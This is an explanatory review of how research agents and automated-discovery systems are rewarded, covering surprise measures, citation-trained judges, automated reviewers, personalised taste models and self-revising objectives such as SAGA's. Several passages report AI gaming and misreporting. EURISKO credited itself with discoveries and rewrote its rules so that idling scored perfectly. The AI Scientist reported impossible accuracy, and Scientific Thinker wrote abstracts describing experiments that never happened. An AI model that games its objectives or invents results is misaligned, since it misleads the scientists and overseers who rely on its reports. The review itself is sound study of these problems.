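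Putting the corrected surprise into the reward led the search to explore different hypotheses, but it found almost the same number of lasting surprises. To find more, Agarwal and colleagues had to change how the system chose among the proposed hypotheses. They removed duplicates, filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings made likely or unlikely, and preferred those least similar to past ones. Together these changes raised the number of lasting surprises by about 31% in runs of 500 experiments. Surprise was still measured by a language model's change of belief, so the gain doesn't show that people would value the extra results.

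### Separating support from value

A single measure of surprise doesn't distinguish claims that are well supported but trivial from claims that are important but poorly supported. *STATEFUL DISCOVERY* (Chen, Liu and Yang, 2026) scores each claim separately for *evidential support* and *discovery value*, both from 1 to 5. Support depends on whether the results justify the claim, and value on how much the claim adds to a simple first analysis of the same data. The judge assumes the claim is true when scoring value, so a false but ambitious claim can score 5. The paper therefore counts a claim as high quality only if it scores at least 4 on both.

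The StatefulDiscovery system keeps a written record of patterns, hypotheses, evidence and unresolved questions. For each pattern it investigates, it states a main hypothesis, some alternatives, and checks for errors in the data or analysis. It then assesses whether the results support, weaken or refute each hypothesis. In a separate step, it decides whether to continue, switch to another pattern or stop. An unexpected result can start a new investigation, but the system doesn't treat it as a discovery by itself.

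In one example, the system found that reading faster was associated with a larger loss of accuracy for people with dyslexia. A statistical model supported the pattern, and differences between the pages people read didn't explain it. But repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data gave inconclusive results, so the system kept its claim cautious. AutoDiscovery could have rewarded the first result as soon as it shifted the language model's beliefs.

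Chen and colleagues compared the system with four others on 40 datasets, without giving any of them a question. Each system used the language model Qwen3.5-plus and could run code up to 40 times. OpenEvolve is an open-source system based on AlphaEvolve, and SAGA changes its own scoring rules as it works. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the claims.

| System | Support | Value | Claims | High-quality claims |
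|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 4.22 | 2.47 | 381 | 47 (12.3%) |
| AutoDiscovery | 3.70 | 2.59 | 387 | 36 (9.3%) |
| OpenEvolve | 4.78 | 1.44 | 351 | 16 (4.6%) |
| SAGA | 3.80 | 2.66 | 250 | 52 (20.8%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | 3.76 | 3.09 | 261 | 64 (24.5%) |

OpenEvolve's claims were the best supported but the least valuable. About a fifth described file formats or which data were available, and most of the rest were simple associations or summaries. AutoDiscovery produced fewer high-quality claims than the plain coding agent, which suggests that surprise is a poor proxy for quality on this measure. However, AutoDiscovery could run code only 40 times, and its tree search was designed for longer runs.

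StatefulDiscovery's small lead over SAGA could be due to chance, and SAGA found more high-quality claims on the 21 biology datasets. But the judge preferred StatefulDiscovery's full set of claims to SAGA's on 31 of the 40 datasets. Two human raters checked samples of 120 claims for each score, and the judge was within one point of their average for 92% of the value scores and 86% of the support scores. An error of one point can still move a claim across the threshold of 4.

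Keeping a separate written record seems to improve support. When Chen and colleagues left the same information in the conversation instead, average value rose slightly to 3.27, but support fell to 3.11 and the number of high-quality claims dropped from 64 to 24.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a change of belief isn't always progress. Their system, EpiCompass, also gives credit for finding a gap in the current explanations or a new direction to explore. A language model judges this gain in words, without calculating a number.

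Yu and colleagues tested the system on problems with a hidden law, such as an altered law of gravity, so they could check its answers directly. The system beat the alternatives on the main measure in every combination of three benchmarks and three models. Before building it, they had examined failures by a simpler agent on two of the benchmarks. In about a quarter of these failures, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept believing the hypothesis. An objective based on the agent's reported beliefs would miss such evidence.

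### Accurate beliefs without a search for evidence

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would form accurate beliefs without seeking evidence for itself. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system is meant to weigh theories according to Bayes' rule. It has no goals in the world, which Bengio and colleagues think would make it safer than an agent. They suggest using it to help human researchers and to block other AI systems' actions that are too likely to cause harm.

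One standard way to reward accurate beliefs is to give a system the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. If it believes that a claim has a probability of 0.75, its expected score for reporting *q* is

0.75 log *q* + 0.25 log(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* is 0.75, so the system does best by reporting its true belief. But if it could also choose the questions, it could get an almost perfect score by asking whether 2 + 2 = 4. A system that sought information would never choose that question, because it would learn nothing from the answer. An objective that rewards accuracy therefore works only if something else picks the questions.

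People could choose the experiments, using the Scientist AI's estimates of how much they would learn from each one. Software could also propose experiments, rank them by expected information gain and run the top-ranked one. That would save people time, but the whole system would then be an agent that seeks information, even if the part that makes predictions has no goals. Like the ideal knowledge-seeking agent, it would also ignore which facts matter unless people added another criterion.

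In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop the approach. Critics had already objected to this general kind of system. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own data and experiments will learn better than systems which only answer questions, so developers will be under pressure to build agents. The argument is strongest for research that depends on new experiments, and weaker where people already have more data than they can interpret. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) raises a different problem. If people ask an accurate predictor what a future research paper will contain, it may predict a paper written by a dangerous AI system, and that prediction could be harmful even if accurate.

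A Scientist AI given the measurements available in 1855 might have included something like Maxwell's theory among its explanations, but someone would still have had to ask whether an electric spark could send a signal across a room.

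## Interestingness and judged importance

Good researchers have *research taste*, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing before the results are in. An AI system could earn rewards for choosing questions that a good judge would choose, but judges may be assessing different things. *Current interest* is how much an idea appeals to a particular person or group now. *Predicted reception* is a forecast of how a research community will respond to the idea, through reviews, funding or citations. *Long-run importance* is the extent to which later knowledge and practice depend on the idea.

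The interest an idea attracts can differ from how important it turns out to be. Thomson's vortex atoms interested many physicists and mathematicians after 1867, and a forecast of their enthusiasm would have been correct. Physicists later abandoned the theory, but the tables of knots that Peter Guthrie Tait had compiled in the hope of classifying atoms became an early part of the mathematical theory of knots. Mendel's experiments attracted little interest in 1866 and turned out to be among the most important in biology.

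| Notion | What settles it | How long that takes | A judge that can supply a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current interest | Someone's reaction | Minutes | A person, or a model that imitates people's reactions |
| Predicted reception | Reviews and citations | Months or years | A model trained or instructed to predict them |
| Long-run importance | What later work depends on | Often decades | None that works in time |

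In practice, therefore, designers who want long-run importance have to use one of the other two as a proxy.

### Asking a model what people find interesting

An agent rewarded for learning progress can keep practicing skills that are easy to improve but pointless. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) give the example in *OMNI* of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. They doubted that any formula could define "interesting" without loopholes, so they used a language model to judge what is interesting. They reasoned that people constantly write about what interests and bores them, and that language models learn from that writing.

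OMNI gives each task a weight based on how fast the agent's success rate is changing. The language model reads a list of what the agent already does well and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones start with equal weights, the share of practice spent on interesting tasks rises from 14% to more than 99%.

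Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They used 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible tasks. An agent that practised random tasks learned 4 of them, including 3 interesting ones. With learning progress alone, the agent learned 55, including 9 interesting ones, and with OMNI it learned 82, including 14 interesting ones. (These are medians of ten runs.)

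The filter clearly helped, but the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were boring. These were repetitions of the interesting tasks or, in further tests, combinations and rewordings of them. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise a near-duplicate, which is much easier than recognising an important question. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) uses this ability more directly, comparing each new task with the most similar ones in an archive before adding it. The evidence is less encouraging for research hypotheses, since rewarding AutoDiscovery for hypotheses that a model judged interesting didn't make its hypotheses more interesting to people.

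### Automated reviewers

Peer review is a more formal kind of judgement. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, the system that Sakana reported in *Nature*. It proposes ideas, discards those too similar to existing work, runs experiments and writes a paper. An Automated Reviewer then writes five reviews following a major conference's guidelines. Each review scores the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and a final step combines the five into a decision to accept or reject.

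Yamada and colleagues compared these decisions with those of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The human figures in the table come from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
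|---|---|---|---|
| People (NeurIPS 2021) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The 2025 papers appeared after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the decisions. The Automated Reviewer's balanced accuracy on these papers matches the human figure, but it accepted about half of the papers that fell short of the conference's standard, while people rejected about half of those that met it. This leniency matters if the Automated Reviewer's decisions are used as a reward. If 10 of 100 generated papers met the standard, it would accept about 8 of them and 47 of the other 90.

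Using five reviews reduces random variation but not the mistakes they share. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer of each paper on a combination of three quality criteria. But the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers may therefore offer few different opinions, even when the individual reviews are good.

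Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to an ICLR workshop, after choosing the most promising outputs by hand. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew the successful paper, as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team's researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

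A reviewer who sees only the finished paper can also miss serious faults. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a test in which a later version of The AI Scientist reported 95% or even 100% accuracy on a task, although the testers had added enough noise to the data to make such accuracy impossible. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which the auditor detected problems like this with 53.7% accuracy from the paper alone and 81.5% accuracy with records of the work as well. Automated reviewers that supply rewards should therefore read the code and logs too.

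### Learning to predict citations

Citations show which papers other researchers used, or at least mentioned. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict citations and uses its predictions to train another model to propose ideas.

Let *cₜ(p)* be the number of new citations that paper *p* receives in year *t*. Tong and colleagues define the paper's potential impact as the expected total over all future years:

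*I(p)* = Σₜ E[*cₜ(p)*]

This sum may be infinite for a paper that researchers never stop citing. Two such papers can still be compared if the difference between their running totals approaches a limit, and the definition uses only the sign of that limit.

Tong and colleagues used citation counts to date because the training data can't include future citations. They paired papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time, so that older papers and busier subfields wouldn't have an advantage. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but a pair with 100 and 80 doesn't. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

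The model they trained, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations. For each pair, the training procedure samples eight answers and gives each a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation)

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the pair.

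In the tests, the model saw each pair of papers twice, with the order reversed the second time, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. This helps explain why the smallest model scored only 5.3% before training. Part of its rise to 61.9% after training came from learning to ignore the order.

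The table gives the results for the version with 30 billion parameters. Altmetric scores measure online attention.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers kept out of training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

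GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on the first test without this training. Scientific Judge led by 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and GPT-5.4 Thinking was ahead in computer science. But the training brought a much weaker model to about GPT-5.4 Thinking's level.

These comparisons are easier than most choices in research. In the first test, the papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count. The ICLR pairs came only from the top and bottom tenths of submissions by average rating. The 2025 papers had only about 7 to 19 months to collect citations, so the 83.1% measures foresight over that period and is weak evidence about lasting importance.

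Some of what the model learned concerns fame. In one test it correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would have more citations than a paper about extracting information from documents. Its written reasoning included the claim that Google DeepMind's reports get a lot of media attention. Media attention is a sensible basis for forecasting citations, but it isn't a reason to prefer the science. Fame can't account for all of the improvement, because training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points when Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on very similar topics.

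### A tournament for new ideas

The second model, Scientific Thinker, reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study. There is no correct answer to check the proposal against, so the training procedure samples eight ideas and has a smaller version of Scientific Judge compare every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. This reward is entirely relative, so the best of eight poor ideas scores as highly as the best of eight good ones.

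The language models GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro compared pairs of ideas as if they were papers and voted on which would get more citations. They preferred the ideas of the trained 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker to those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, and in 83.0% when the starting papers dated from after the training period. No person rated the ideas or carried them out. The three models' majority vote had correctly predicted which paper was cited more in 84.4% of the benchmark's pairs. But Scientific Thinker had been trained against a similar judge, unlike those papers' authors.

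Much of the gain didn't depend on citations. When a language model that hadn't been trained on citations supplied the tournament rewards, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0% of comparisons with the original model, and 70.5% for the later papers. Training the judge on citations raised these win rates by 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points. The rest of the gain may reflect preferences that language models already share.

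Another problem is that Scientific Thinker writes each proposal as the abstract of a finished paper, and the published examples describe successful experiments that never took place. One proposes a bonus for unusual attempts in reinforcement learning and reports that it recovered more correct answers. A judge that predicts citations from this abstract may score the idea higher because of the invented result. One reason Gemini 3 Pro gave for preferring this proposal was that it was "better-branded".

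### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations combine the choices of many people, who may disagree about what is interesting. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) try to learn the taste of one researcher at a time. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 ideas, which other models had written in response to 400 real research requests. The team then trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores.

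Each reward model predicted its own rater's preferences better than any of the others did. The model trained on the first PhD researcher's ratings put 76.6% of pairs of ideas in the order that researcher preferred, compared with 74.7% for the model trained on the second PhD researcher's ratings and between 54% and 67% for those trained on language models' ratings. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0% for the matching model, 74.6% for the first researcher's and between 46% and 62% for the language models'. Some of the gap between the researchers' reward models and the language models' may arise because only the language models' also received a literature review. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that a language model's idea of what is interesting can stand in for a particular scientist's.

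TIGER then trains a small language model to write ideas that the reward model scores highly. Before scoring, a second model rewrites each idea in neutral language so that promotional wording doesn't earn extra reward. A third model deducts points for ideas that are unoriginal, impractical, insignificant, incoherent or unfaithful to earlier work. TIGER also deducts points for excessive length and for ignoring the required format.

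The two researchers compared TIGER's ideas with those of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, without knowing which was which. One preferred TIGER in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. If they had no preference, they would still choose TIGER at least 36 times out of 60 about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that personalisation worked. Tests on a version trained for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters, suggest that the general quality judge mattered more than the reward for personal taste. Terra preferred the full system in 69 of 76 comparisons with a version that lacked the quality judge, and in 51 of 76 with a version that lacked the taste reward.

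A reward for personal taste could help a scientist who wants ideas that suit their own research programme. But it measures current interest, and a scientist can be enthusiastic about a question that proves unproductive. Gu and colleagues note that assessing the ideas' scientific impact would require carrying out the studies.

### Papers that nobody cites for decades

A judge trained on citations learns from the counts on the day someone collects them, so the same paper can be a better or worse example depending on the date. If someone had paired Mendel's paper with a popular botany paper from 1866, Mendel's would have been the worse example until 1900 and probably the better one a few decades later.

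Citation researchers call a paper that is recognized late a *sleeping beauty*. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) measures delayed recognition with an index that compares a paper's citations each year with a straight line from its citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. If a paper starts at zero and peaks at 20 citations in year 20, the line passes through 10 in year 10, so a paper with one citation that year is 9 below the line. The index divides each year's shortfall by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none) and adds up the results. A high total means the paper went unnoticed for a long time before its peak.

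A 1980 paper on delayed recognition by Eugene Garfield, a founder of citation analysis, was itself recognized late. *Forsaking your own* (2025) calculates that Garfield's paper drew few citations for 26 years. Its citations picked up only after Anthony van Raan introduced the name "sleeping beauty" for such papers in 2004, and 141 of its next 187 citations came from papers that also cited van Raan.

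Other studies have looked for many such cases at once. *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) searched for pairs of papers that researchers began to cite together only after a long delay, and found 1,196. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply neglected paper will ever be recognized falls rapidly the longer it is neglected. Papers recognized after the longest neglect are therefore rare, but they can be useful. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the late-recognized papers found in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science concerned practical applications.

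Predicting which neglected papers will later become widely cited is especially hard. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015) points out that existing models of citation growth could not predict this, because they all assume that a paper either attracts citations early or never attracts many. Tong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that modelling how citations change over time may help. That could identify papers with a typical pattern of late growth, but a paper with no citations yet has no pattern to learn from.

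A paper that becomes popular late wasn't necessarily important all along. *A mathematical theory of citing* simulates scientists who choose references at random, and some papers in the simulation go unnoticed for ten years and then become popular. Some real papers with this pattern, known as sleeping beauties, may likewise owe their success to luck. This makes citations a worse measure of importance, since a great paper can be neglected at first and an ordinary one can become popular later.

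### When good reception becomes the target

Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Publication already has this problem because researchers' careers depend on publishing. Liu and colleagues model how AI could make the problem worse.

In their model, authors choose between *acceptance-oriented* research, which they design to please reviewers, and *exploratory* research, which has less certain rewards. Reviewers choose between checking papers carefully and relying on *proxy assessment*, which means judging them by cheap signs of quality. Let *x* be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work and *y* the share of reviews that use proxy assessment. The advantage of each shortcut is

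- for authors, α + β*y*
- for reviewers, γ + κ*x*

When β is positive, acceptance-oriented work is rewarded more as proxy assessment spreads. When κ is positive, more acceptance-oriented work increases the reviewing load, which makes proxy assessment more tempting.

Suppose a publication is worth 10 to an author. An acceptance-oriented paper takes resources worth 2 to produce, and an exploratory one takes resources worth 4. Careful reviewers accept 20% of acceptance-oriented papers and 60% of exploratory ones, so exploratory work has the higher expected net value, 2 versus 0. Proxy reviewers accept 60% of acceptance-oriented papers and 30% of exploratory ones, so acceptance-oriented work has the higher expected net value, 4 versus −1. This gives α = −2 and β = 7, and the two kinds of research have equal expected net value when *y* = 2/7, or about 29%. If AI tools reduce the resources needed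 for an acceptance-oriented paper from 2 to 1, the threshold falls to 1/7, or about 14%.

Under certain conditions, the system has two stable outcomes. In one, authors explore and reviewers review carefully, and in the other, both take the shortcut. The second is hard to escape because an author who switches alone gets rejected and a reviewer who switches alone does more work for little reward. Audits and rewards for careful reviewing can change this if they are large enough. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so the model shows a danger but doesn't estimate how close any real conference is to it.

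If an automated reviewer relies on superficial signs, a research agent trained only on its scores is in the position of an author for whom *y* is 1. The agent can also adjust to the reviewer's weaknesses much faster than people can. Liu and colleagues cite an adversarial test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of papers that described invented experiments. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance.

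Rewarding research for being well received could also narrow what scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) analyses 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI tools had more professional success, but AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and a 22% reduction in how much they engaged with one another's work. Research that used AI tended to move towards areas with the most data.

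This evidence is indirect. The paper covers several eras of AI tools, most of which had nothing to do with research agents or citation rewards, and scientists who adopt AI may already prefer topics with plenty of data. But a citation reward would further encourage agents to crowd into popular areas, because papers there have more potential readers to cite them. Tong and colleagues remove that incentive from the judge's training by comparing papers only within a subfield, but this doesn't stop an idea generator from learning that fashionable topics are rewarded.

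### A field with no community yet

The hardest case for a learned judge is a field that doesn't exist yet. In 1855 there were no radio engineers whose reviews or citations a model could have learned from. A model trained on the physics of the day would have learned what interested people who worked on telegraphs, batteries and magnets. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute argues more broadly in Undark that a predictive model captures only "a small slice" of science as a shared practice.

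Results on unfamiliar fields partly address this concern. Tong and colleagues trained another version of the 30-billion-parameter judge only on computer science papers, and its accuracy still rose from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics. It may have learned to recognize something that many communities value, such as methods that other people can easily reuse, and a new field's community might value that too.

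However, these fields were new only to the judge's citation training. The underlying language model had probably read many papers from them during its earlier training, and each field had an established community with its own journals and standards. Biology was missing entirely from the citation data, but the full judge's gain of 5.6 points there amounts to only nine pairs out of 160. A stricter test would train a model only on older papers, then compare its choices with co-authorship records of the fields that emerged later.

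Another reply is that human funders also have to decide before a new field has a community. Their record is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, in which highly novel proposals received lower scores. They also cite a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, in which people were more likely to select proposals that humans had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not. It would therefore be unfair to demand perfect foresight from an AI judge, but AI judges may still be worse than people at recognising the start of a field.

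Human funding also has an advantage over a single learned judge, because a researcher rejected by one funder can try another. Suppose five judges give one proposal scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and another 10, 4, 4, 4 and 4. A judge trained on the average opinion would choose the first, which averages 6 against 5.2. A system that let each judge fund its favourite would also support the second. Separate reward models for different researchers, like TIGER's, could provide such judges if the researchers really disagree. Such a system would fund more failures, since most ideas that only one judge likes are probably unpopular for good reason, but work in a new field could start before a majority of judges favoured it.

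## Objectives that the system revises itself

Scientists often learn what to value from the research itself. A chemist who sets out to make a more potent drug may find that the potent compounds hardly dissolve, and start to consider solubility too. Some researchers therefore propose that a research system produce its own objectives as well as results, and revise both as it learns.

### AM and EURISKO

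In his 1976 doctoral thesis at Stanford, Douglas Lenat described AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematics without a target theorem. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 *heuristics*, rules of thumb for creating new concepts and judging how interesting they are. Each concept had a numerical worth, and AM worked on whatever task its heuristics rated most promising. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, it looked for numbers with very few of them, and so arrived at the primes.

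Lenat's program AM could change a concept's worth rating but not the heuristics that produced the ratings. Lenat concluded that this was why AM stopped finding interesting concepts, since heuristics that worked for sets worked less well for the concepts AM had built from sets. In his next program, EURISKO, heuristics also had worth ratings, and they could rate and rewrite one another.

One of EURISKO's new heuristics soon had almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. He also recalled nights when EURISKO changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then did nothing until morning, which fully satisfied the new rules because it made no errors. Lenat had to add some code that the program could not modify.

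EURISKO did better when an external test, rather than its own ratings, determined what worked. Lenat used it to design fleets for the war game Traveller, testing them in simulated battles, and won the American championship in 1981 and 1982. But he also checked the results each morning and removed bad rules, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

### How SAGA changes its objectives

Du, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, use language models to revise objectives. Their system, SAGA, has an inner loop that searches for candidates with high scores on the current objectives. An outer loop then decides what the next search should aim for:

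1. The *planner* reads the overall goal and the latest analysis, then proposes objectives. Each has a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and, if needed, a weight.
2. The *implementer* turns each objective into code that can score a candidate. It reuses existing code where possible. Otherwise it looks for a method on the web, writes a program and tests it. If it can't find a reliable way to compute an objective, the planner has to revise the plan.
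3. The *optimiser* runs the inner loop.
4. The *analyser* examines the scores and the candidates, looks for faults that the objectives missed, and decides whether to continue.

After the last round, a separate *selector* can compare the candidates from every round against the original goal. It can then still choose a good candidate from the first round, even if the objective later changed.

The system has three levels of human involvement. In *co-pilot* mode, scientists review both the proposed objectives and the analysis. In *semi-pilot* mode, they comment only on the analysis. In *autopilot* mode, the system runs without them.

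One of SAGA's tasks was to design a process for separating butanol from water. With purity as the only objective, the optimiser produced designs that separated the liquids well but included equipment that did nothing, because extra equipment didn't lower the score. SAGA then added objectives for complexity and efficient use of materials, and its later designs were cheaper, though purity varied slightly.

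### The antibiotic run

Du and colleagues also asked SAGA to design new antibiotics that would be effective, safe and suitable as drugs. They supplied five initial objectives: high predicted activity against bacteria, novelty, low predicted toxicity to human cells, no structural features typical of known antibiotics, and similarity to molecules that a supplier could make. SAGA multiplied the scores, so a very low score on one objective was hard to offset with a high score on another.

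In the first round of an autopilot run, mean predicted activity rose from 0.0008 to 0.1051 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean drug-likeness, a score based on properties such as size and solubility in fat, fell by 0.054 to 0.725, and predicted safety fell by 0.071 to 0.751. The analyser found a correlation of −0.37 between activity and drug-likeness, because the more active molecules tended to be larger and more complex. It also found that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines and 40% contained morpholine rings, two chemical groups that the body may break down quickly.

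The planner responded with two new objectives. One was a metabolic stability score, which starts at 1 and loses 0.15 for each primary amine of a certain kind, 0.12 for each morpholine ring, 0.18 for each exposed phenol and 0.10 for each of certain carbonyl groups. A molecule with one such amine and one morpholine ring therefore scores 0.73. The other was a stricter drug-likeness score. For example, it multiplies the usual score by 0.9 for each rotatable bond beyond six, and it also penalises molecules that are too heavy. The next search moved the best molecules towards combining high activity with high drug-likeness.

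An expert later approved the stability score, but it is still a proxy. It penalises only four kinds of chemical group, so a search could find molecules that score well but break down quickly for some other reason.

The run is a modest example of a system finding its own objective. The instructions had already asked for drug-likeness, so the planner was partly turning that request into a formula. The instructions did not mention metabolic stability, although medicinal chemists routinely consider it.

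### Comparison with a fixed objective

Du and colleagues compared SAGA with its optimiser running alone on the initial objectives. The optimiser alone raised predicted activity but ended with much lower drug-likeness. The evaluation used 11 measures that were unavailable to SAGA during the run. Six of them concerned drug-likeness, which was not among the initial objectives.

The comparison therefore shows that leaving out an objective can worsen the results and that a language model can supply the missing objective. It doesn't show that SAGA does better than a fixed list that a chemist has spent an afternoon improving. When Du and colleagues gave the objectives from SAGA's autopilot run to REINVENT4, an existing program for designing molecules, its results also improved. This suggests that much of the benefit came from better objectives, and less from changing them during the search.

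It is also unclear how much the later revisions helped. Du and colleagues credit the stability and drug-likeness scores with raising the share of molecules that passed their tests. But SAGA added both scores after the first iteration, and in their supplementary analysis the researchers found no obvious improvement from objectives introduced after that point. The three levels of human involvement also gave similar results on this task.

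### Results in the laboratory

The team tested 28 compounds on *E. coli*. People helped choose these compounds, although Du and colleagues describe them as SAGA's top designs. The team looked for close relatives of SAGA's molecules that two suppliers could make, scored them again, and had an expert pick from those that passed.

Four of the compounds reduced bacterial growth by more than 80% at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a substance that helps molecules get through the bacterium's outer membrane. The most potent, compound 4, was effective at 16 micrograms per millilitre, while the other three needed 128. Only compound 8, one of the weaker three, had little toxicity to human cells at its effective dose. Its structure also differs considerably from those of known antibiotics. Du and colleagues present it as a starting point that needs to become more potent and better at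 entering bacteria. They report no laboratory tests of molecules from the fixed-objective version, so these results can't show whether revising the objectives helped.

SAGA also designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) to bind PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. In a co-pilot run, a scientist noticed that the predicted shape of the binding loops was uncertain, and so required one loop to contain a helix. Soon all 100 candidates met this requirement, so it no longer helped to choose among them. The scientist then added an objective for contact with the part of PD-L1 that matters for treatment. In this case people supplied the most important revisions, and SAGA wrote the code to score candidates against them.

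Three of the 24 tested nanobodies bound to PD-L1, with dissociation constants of 300 to 400 nanomolar (lower values mean tighter binding). SAGA's combined score distinguished these three from the rest with a *p*-value of 0.03, while none of the individual measures had a *p*-value below 0.05. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the combined score, because only three nanobodies bound and the team tested many measures.

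### Letting objectives vote

SAGA can replace one faulty set of objectives with another. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) try to reduce this risk by keeping many objectives and combining their rankings. They applied the method to 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set *N* variables to true or false so that every clause in a long list holds. Each clause names three conditions and holds if at least one is true. Choosing an objective for 3-SAT solvers is hard because a solver that is fast with 100 variables may be very slow with 1,000, and large tests take a lot of computation.

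People fixed the goal, the roles of four language-model agents, the test problems, the computing limits and the voting rule. They also supplied a starting expert objective, which used results on smaller problems to predict how much computation a 2,000-variable problem would take. The agents wrote new solvers and objectives, and the combined archive held 414 solver designs and 42 objectives.

Every objective ranks all the solvers. The voting rule measures agreement between two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Before rescaling, the weight of objective *i* is

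*wᵢ* = max(median τ with the other objectives, 0) × 0.9^age

where age counts the rounds since an agent created it. An objective with a median agreement of 0.6 that is five rounds old has a weight of 0.35, so a new one with an agreement of 0.4 counts for slightly more. Each solver's overall score is the weighted average of its ranks. A supervising agent also reviews the objectives every so often and can raise or lower their weights.

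The leading solver needed about 125,000 steps on typical problems with 1,810 variables, compared with 3.1 million for a tuned version of the original solver. On problems with 2,560 variables, it needed about 655,000 steps, while the tuned original had solved fewer than half of them after 25 million. That is more than 38 times as many steps, though the difference in running time may not be the same. The gain depended on the type of problem. On one other family of 3-SAT problems, the leading solver took 124,000 steps and the tuned original took 71,000.

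In further runs, Zhang and colleagues compared the vote with fixed objectives. The table gives the largest problem size at which each run's best solver solved more than half of the test problems. Every run started from a solver that could handle 453 variables.

| Objective | After 56 new designs | At the end | Designs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving vote | 905 | 1,280 | 166 |
| Evolving vote without the supervising agent | 905 | 905 | 166 |
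| Fixed expert objective, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 | 166 |
| Fixed expert objective, second run | 640 | 640 | 166 |
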